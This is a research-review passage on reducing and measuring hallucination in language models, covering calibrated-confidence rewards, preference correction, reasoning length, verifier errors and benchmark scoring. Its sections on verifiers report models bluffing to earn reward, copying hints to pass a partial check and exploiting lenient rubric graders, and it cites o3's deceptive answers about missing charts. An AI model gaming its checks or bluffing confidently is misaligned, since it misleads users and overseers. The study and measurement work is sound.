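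Some methods make models abstain too often. One baseline in the study, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in training. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before. The model trained with the separate score for abstaining got 84.6% right. Its training scored the model's own answers and reinforced those that scored well, whereas R-Tuning only trained the model to imitate a fixed set of replies.

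### Rewarding an honest confidence score

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best answer along with a probability that the answer is right. The user can then apply whatever threshold suits the situation. For this to work, training has to reward honest probabilities, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the Brier score for this purpose. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the result $a$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

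$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the squared difference averages $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, so the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears when $q = p$, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 if it reports 60%, 0.27 if it reports 90% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

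Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared penalty with the logarithmic loss from pretraining would bring this problem back, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the single point for being right. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

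Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, where each question requires combining two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They also trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

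| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Binary | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Binary | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Binary | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the binary reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as would be expected if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Asking this model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

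The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. An average gap of 21 points is still large, and on such questions the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

### Correcting preference pairs

Developers can also correct human preferences that favour false answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. If raters prefer a confident "Sydney" to a plain "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, DPO will make "Sydney" more likely.

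In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If raters had preferred a hallucination to a factual answer, the researchers reversed the preference. They also added a large margin to pairs that differed in factuality, so that training would keep strengthening the model's preference for the factual answer long after ordinary DPO would have slowed down. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs, including some with invented errors. The table gives hallucination rates for four of the seven models.

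| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. The new method did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it had before any of this training.

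GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. The best independent evidence is multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. But a model can guess many of that test's answers from style alone, so this evidence isn't very strong either.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers train them mostly on mathematics, code and similar formal tasks. Early evidence was mixed on whether this helps models get facts right. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA while OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more, and concludes that the effect depends on how developers post-train the model.

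In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models reasoned, without letting them search for answers. Longer reasoning rarely made the models consistently more accurate, and it sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their error rates.

| Model | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA with longer reasoning |
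|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | Up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | Up 9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | Down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Down more than 12 points |

Most of these changes came from shifts in how willing the models were to answer. In gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions where it had abstained after shorter reasoning. In Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions rather than correct answers.

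Zhao and colleagues also read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. In one case, it began with a guess that someone had received an honour "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details and ended with fairly high confidence in the date, which was wrong. On average, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. Much of the extra reasoning at high effort returned to a guess the model had already made.

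They argue that more thinking can't help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because the model only reworks information it already has. This is true of facts the model never learned, but a model may also have learned a fact that it can't recall straight away. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that reasoning helps models reach correct answers they almost never reach without it, partly because recalling related facts helps them recall the right one. If the model hallucinates those related facts, though, its final answer is less likely to be right.

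*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on factual questions with a verifier improved this kind of recall. Telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step also raised its recall by 1.1 to 1.3% on two sets of trivia questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics, so by default models apparently don't reason about trivia as well as they could.

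*PhantomBench* (2026) finds that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, but it does not find that a larger reasoning budget makes them worse. gpt-oss-20b even hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, though it often ran past the token limit at the higher settings, which makes the comparison less reliable. The training that produces reasoning models may therefore matter more than how long they reason, and a reward that never favours abstaining is a likely cause.

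### Looking answers up

Retrieved documents give a model information it never learned, but in the experiment by Wei and colleagues they lowered the original Llama model's error rate by only one point while raising its accuracy from 40.1% to 48.8%. The rest of the gain was matched by a fall in abstentions, from 15.4% to 7.7%. The documents helped much more when combined with the separate score for abstaining, raising accuracy by 18 points while errors rose by three.

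A search can also fail or return a wrong page. Kalai and colleagues note that their proof about binary scoring also applies to models with search, since a wrong guess after a failed search still loses no points. Yona and colleagues add that a model needs an estimate of its own certainty to determine when to search and whether to rely on a page that contradicts what it has learned. They cite evidence that current search agents search far more often than necessary.

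### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, no penalty for errors can make it abstain on only the questions it would get wrong. A heavy penalty will make it withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

The Brier-score experiment shows how large this problem can be. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the Brier score had an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained with the binary reward. But a model that was right 62% of the time and said "62%" after every answer would score about 0.24. Most of the improvement could therefore come from stating average accuracy, and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a 69% chance of receiving higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, even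 though two-thirds of the questions lacked a paragraph needed to answer them.

Labels for what a model doesn't know also go out of date as it learns. Wei and colleagues marked a question as unknown if the model failed it in all 256 attempts, then tried rewarding abstention on those questions. Adding this reward to the separate score for abstaining lowered the model's result on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest this happened because the labels stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed. Yona and colleagues describe the same problem with fine-tuning on example expressions of doubt. An example that accurately expresses one model's doubt may be wrong for another model, or for the same model later.

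Their alternative is to make a model's wording match how consistently it would answer. The model would say "I'm confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" when it might well give a different one. A developer can check this without knowing the right answer, and an unsure answer can still be useful to someone who can look it up. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will still sound confident, and popular misconceptions are likely to cause such mistakes.

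### When the reward misses the truth

What a verifier rewards also depends on which claims it checks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied rewarding a model for calling a program correct, whether or not it was. Models that were better at producing checkable evidence bluffed less. This makes sense if bluffing and producing evidence are competing ways to earn reward. Suppose an unchecked "correct" earns half a point and a verified demonstration of a bug earns a full point. A model that can demonstrate 30% of bugs earns more by calling every faulty program correct, while one that can demonstrate 80% earns more by looking for the bug.

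An answer can pass a check and still be wrong if the check covers only part of it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to apply a series of replacements to a string, but the verifier checked only the last pair of characters. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the same reward as solving the problem.

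Language-model verifiers make mistakes that are harder to spot, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of training a model with a verifier that makes such mistakes. For medical and scientific questions, the verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a stronger reference panel judged whether the verifier had given credit correctly.

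When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for medical questions, about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training did not deserve credit. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points, with generators of three different sizes. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply throughout training, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen steady progress, even though the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off.

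## Testing which target a model has met

A rising training reward may mean only that a model is getting better at satisfying its verifier, so developers also run separate tests. A test score can measure how much people like an answer, how closely it resembles real examples, or whether it is right. If replacing a right answer with a convincing wrong one would leave the score unchanged, the test doesn't measure correctness. A Turing test fails this check, for example, because GPT-4.5 could win 73% of its games whether or not its answers were true.

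### Scores for appeal and realism

On a preference leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, usually on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

A less accurate model can lead such a board even if users are good at spotting errors. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 60%, independently of each other, but B's answers are better laid out. On 54% of questions, both are right or both are wrong, and users then choose B four times out of five. If users always choose the right answer when only one is right, B still wins 61% of comparisons. If they notice the error only half the time and otherwise choose by layout as before, B wins 71%, a lead of about 150 points.

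Organisers can reduce this effect by adding style to the formula:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings, $d$ is the difference in length or formatting, and $\gamma$, estimated from the votes, is how much that difference sways voters. The ratings compare the models as if their answers had the same style. This corrects only for measured features, so an invented detail or a confident tone can still win votes.

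Separate scores for style and substance are easier to interpret than an overall rating, which can hide differences between models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found two of Anthropic's models effectively tied overall on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on analysis and on meeting set criteria, while Claude Opus 5 was ahead on presentation.

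For generated images, the usual realism score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network trained to recognise objects converts each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. The tester calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers for real images ($P$) and generated ones ($Q$), and then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

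This is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. A lower FID means the generated images, taken together, are more like the real ones.

FID does not compare each restored image with its original. If a hospital's program swapped the restored scans among patients so that each received someone else's, its FID would stay the same, but its error against the true scans would rise sharply. Because of the perception-distortion trade-off, a developer who reports only one of these numbers may have improved it by making the other worse.

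Error against the true image measures correctness, but an average over pixels can hide a serious mistake. A false tumour 10 pixels across covers about 0.15% of a 256-by-256-pixel scan, so a slight blur over the whole picture could easily add more error than the tumour does. Medical tests therefore also need someone to check for lesions.

### Why one number isn't enough

Questions with known answers test correctness directly. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of factual questions that a model should try to answer correctly as often as possible while getting few wrong. The test counts unattempted questions separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, published with the model in August 2025, gives SimpleQA results without web search. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

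| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But per 100 questions, it gave 49 more wrong answers in return for two more right ones. (The later test by Kalai and colleagues found somewhat lower accuracy for both models but the same pattern.)

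The error rate can't replace accuracy, since gpt-5-thinking-nano made fewer errors than gpt-5-thinking but got only a fifth as many questions right. A model could reach 100% in the last column by answering one easy question and declining all the others. The abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model declined the questions it would have got wrong. Readers who have all three rates can calculate the other measures and apply their own penalty for errors. If a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, gpt-5-thinking scores 15 per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 and o4-mini −51.

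### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most prominent tests report accuracy alone. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two popular leaderboards.

| Benchmarks | What earns points | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
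| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | An answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| SWE-bench | A program change that passes the tests | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions that can be checked | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may score a hallucination higher than an abstention. Its instructions assign a score of 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

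Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many fields, also asks models how confident they are and reports their calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, since wrong answers given with 0% confidence count as perfectly calibrated.

The exam's creators have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the score is still the share of first answers that are right, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer.

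Tests outside the original ten have changed more. In the current version of Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index from nine tests, and 5% of the index now depends on not hallucinating. The rate used for that 5% has an odd effect for very accurate models.

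### What each hallucination rate counts

Two reports can give very different "hallucination rates" for the same answers.

| Measure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, in OpenAI's table | Wrong answers | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | Questions the model didn't get right |
| OpenAI's claim-level rate | Claims with a minor or major error | All factual claims |
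| OpenAI's response-level rate | Responses with at least one major error | All responses |

By the first definition, gpt-5-thinking hallucinated on 40% of the SimpleQA questions. By the second, its rate would be about 89%, because for every 100 questions, there were 45 it didn't get right, and it gave wrong answers to 40 of those. The rates for gpt-5-thinking-nano are 31% and 35%. The second definition shows what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks one.

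OpenAI used the last two measures on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them on the web.

| Comparison | Reduction in false claims, as a share of claims | Reduction in responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% | 44% |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% | 78% |

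These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often a user would encounter an error. The claim-level rate also depends on how much a model writes. A biography with two errors in ten claims has a rate of 20%, and adding ten safe facts halves the rate without correcting anything. Adding safe facts doesn't lower the response-level rate, but that rate counts a response with one major error the same as one with six.

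People who checked the same claims agreed with OpenAI's grader 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, the company concluded that the grader tended to find errors that people had missed. That may well be right, but for a quarter of the claims, the verdict still depended on whether a person or the grader judged them.

OpenAI also used two public sets of prompts for longer factual answers, with o3 as the fact-checker. With or without web browsing, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Since o3 also checked its own answers, it may have missed some of its mistakes, in which case the real difference was larger.

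### Results for the models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at one half. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. Anthropic's models did well mainly by hallucinating less, and OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly by getting more questions right.

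By September 2026, the best scores had risen to the low forties. A new version with 3,000 questions followed in October. It dropped questions that had become too easy or had already been published, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on this version, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives an error rate of about 12%.

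| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 |

The first two rows show how a model can become more accurate without becoming more reliable. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than its predecessor. Per 100 questions, it got about 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong, so its score stayed level. For someone who loses three points per error, the newer model was slightly worse.

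Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. When they don't have the right answer, they nearly always abstain or answer only in part. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, since out of every 100 questions it failed to get 21 right and gave wrong answers to roughly 12 of those. The Gemini models scored no higher than 64 overall, so they can't have got more than about 65% right. Still, either one would be a better choice than Fable 5.2 for a user who loses three points per error, provided it got more than about half the questions right.

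A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a question in Māori to explain how this is possible. A model that has learned no Māori can say so, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

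This way of calculating the rate can penalise a right answer. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of abstaining, its 12 errors would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 21, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index and not hallucinating for 5%, so the test's contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00. Dividing errors by all questions would avoid this.

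Test questions can also leak into training data. Across 86 models, scores on the published and private questions in v1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average. This comparison dates from v1.1's launch, when there had been little time for leaks, so it mainly shows that the published questions are representative. If scores on the published questions later rise above those on the private ones, leakage will be the likely reason.

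### Supported by the reference or actually correct

When a test has thousands of answers, a language model usually grades them. The grader compares each answer with a short reference, and a small change in its instructions can change what the test measures.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the reference answer is "Canberra". The model answers "Canberra, where Parliament House is". The whole answer is correct, but the reference doesn't support the second half. Graders will call the answer a hallucination if they check for support in the reference, but not if they check for factual errors.

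In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They had three small open models answer 300 questions from three common datasets, including TruthfulQA. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking beyond the reference answer where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (0.81 out of 1 after allowing for chance).

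The researchers then had seven language models grade the same answers, once with instructions to look for support in the reference and once with instructions to look for factual errors. The table shows the share of answers that people and the two most capable graders labelled as hallucinations.

| Model that answered | People | GPT-5.4, support | GPT-5.4, correctness | Claude Opus 4.7, support | Claude Opus 4.7, correctness |
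|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 81% | 47% | 48% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 79% | 38% | 45% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 99% | 59% | 54% | 52% |

With the support instructions, GPT-5.4 labelled nearly every answer from Mistral as a hallucination, including 144 that the person had judged correct. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have treated almost the same instructions as a request to look for errors. A more capable grader therefore doesn't solve the problem if the instructions don't specify what to count.

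In another experiment, the researchers removed the extra details from answers before using the support instructions. The share of correct answers labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that these details had caused most of the false alarms.

A matching total can also hide many mistakes. With the correctness instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave Llama almost the same hallucination rate as the person did, but it wrongly flagged 17 answers and missed 18 hallucinations. These mistakes cancel out in a comparison of models, but they all count in a test of a hallucination detector, which has to be right about each answer.

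Valjakka and colleagues recommend stating which criterion a benchmark uses and checking its grader against labels from people who applied the same criterion. Their evidence covers short English answers from older models, and they used one person's labels as the standard. They don't claim that correctness is always the right criterion. If a model is summarising a contract, a true statement that isn't in the contract is still a fault.

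The same distinction matters when reading studies with human judges. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people compared answers from ten chatbots with expert reference answers. Eight of the chatbots had a "deviation" of 78–81%. This score measures how closely an answer preserves the content of one particular reference, and Aledhari and colleagues say that it doesn't assess correctness, so it doesn't show that the chatbots were wrong four times out of five.

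### Graders that accept bluffs and questions chosen to mislead

Graders also accept wrong answers. When Llama-3-8B graded Mistral's answers for correctness, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. More capable graders do much better, but they still sometimes accept a long wrong answer.

Lenient grading favors models that guess over models that abstain. If a grader accepted 10% of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the measured accuracy of o4-mini would rise from 24% to 31.5%, and that of gpt-5-thinking-mini from 22% to 24.6%. o4-mini's lead would grow from two points to about seven because it gives many more wrong answers.

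Some testers use several graders or replace them as better models become available. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grader, chosen for its agreement with people, and most models' overall scores changed by less than a point. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on which of the two graders is used, but both may accept the same kind of bluff.

Style can also sway human judges. In the study by Wen and colleagues, hurried readers approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. Adjusting scores for length helps with one of these biases, and Artificial Analysis does this on HealthBench, a test of health conversations.

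The choice of questions affects the rate too. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built a test of 827 Arabic questions, largely by keeping those that had already led models to hallucinate. Such a test can show which models handle difficult questions better, but its error rates will be far higher than those in everyday use. The test also has a separate label for a response that answers the question but adds an invented fact. Valjakka and colleagues would count this simply as a hallucination.

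### A procedure for a new model

1. Collect several hundred questions like those that users will ask, check the answers by hand and keep the questions private. Record how many the model gets right, gets wrong and declines. If it declines almost nothing and makes many more errors than a cautious model for a few extra right answers, it is guessing. With 500 questions, an error rate of 25% has a margin of error of about four points.

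2. Ask the questions it got wrong several more times. If it keeps giving a popular misconception, it has probably copied a human error. If it gives a different answer each time, it is probably filling a gap in its knowledge.

3. Include questions that nobody could answer. OpenAI did this by removing the images from questions about charts. It classed 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. A specific answer about a missing chart shows that the model is inventing what it can't see.

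4. State a penalty for errors in the prompt, then raise it. The model should decline more questions, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. If it declines no more than before, it is ignoring the penalty. If it declines more but its remaining answers are no more accurate, it can't tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

5. Have people compare its answers with an older model's without knowing which is which, then check the same answers against sources. If people prefer the new answers but they are no more accurate, the model has become more appealing without becoming more correct.

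6. If the model restores images, damage some good originals that it has never seen and compare its restorations with them. Realistic output with false or missing details means that the program has met the indistinguishability target at the expense of correctness.

7. Before relying on any automatic score, check a random sample of the grader's verdicts by hand, including answers it accepted. A grader that mostly errs by accepting wrong answers will favour a model that bluffs, and one that mostly errs by rejecting right answers with extra detail will favour a model that says as little as possible.
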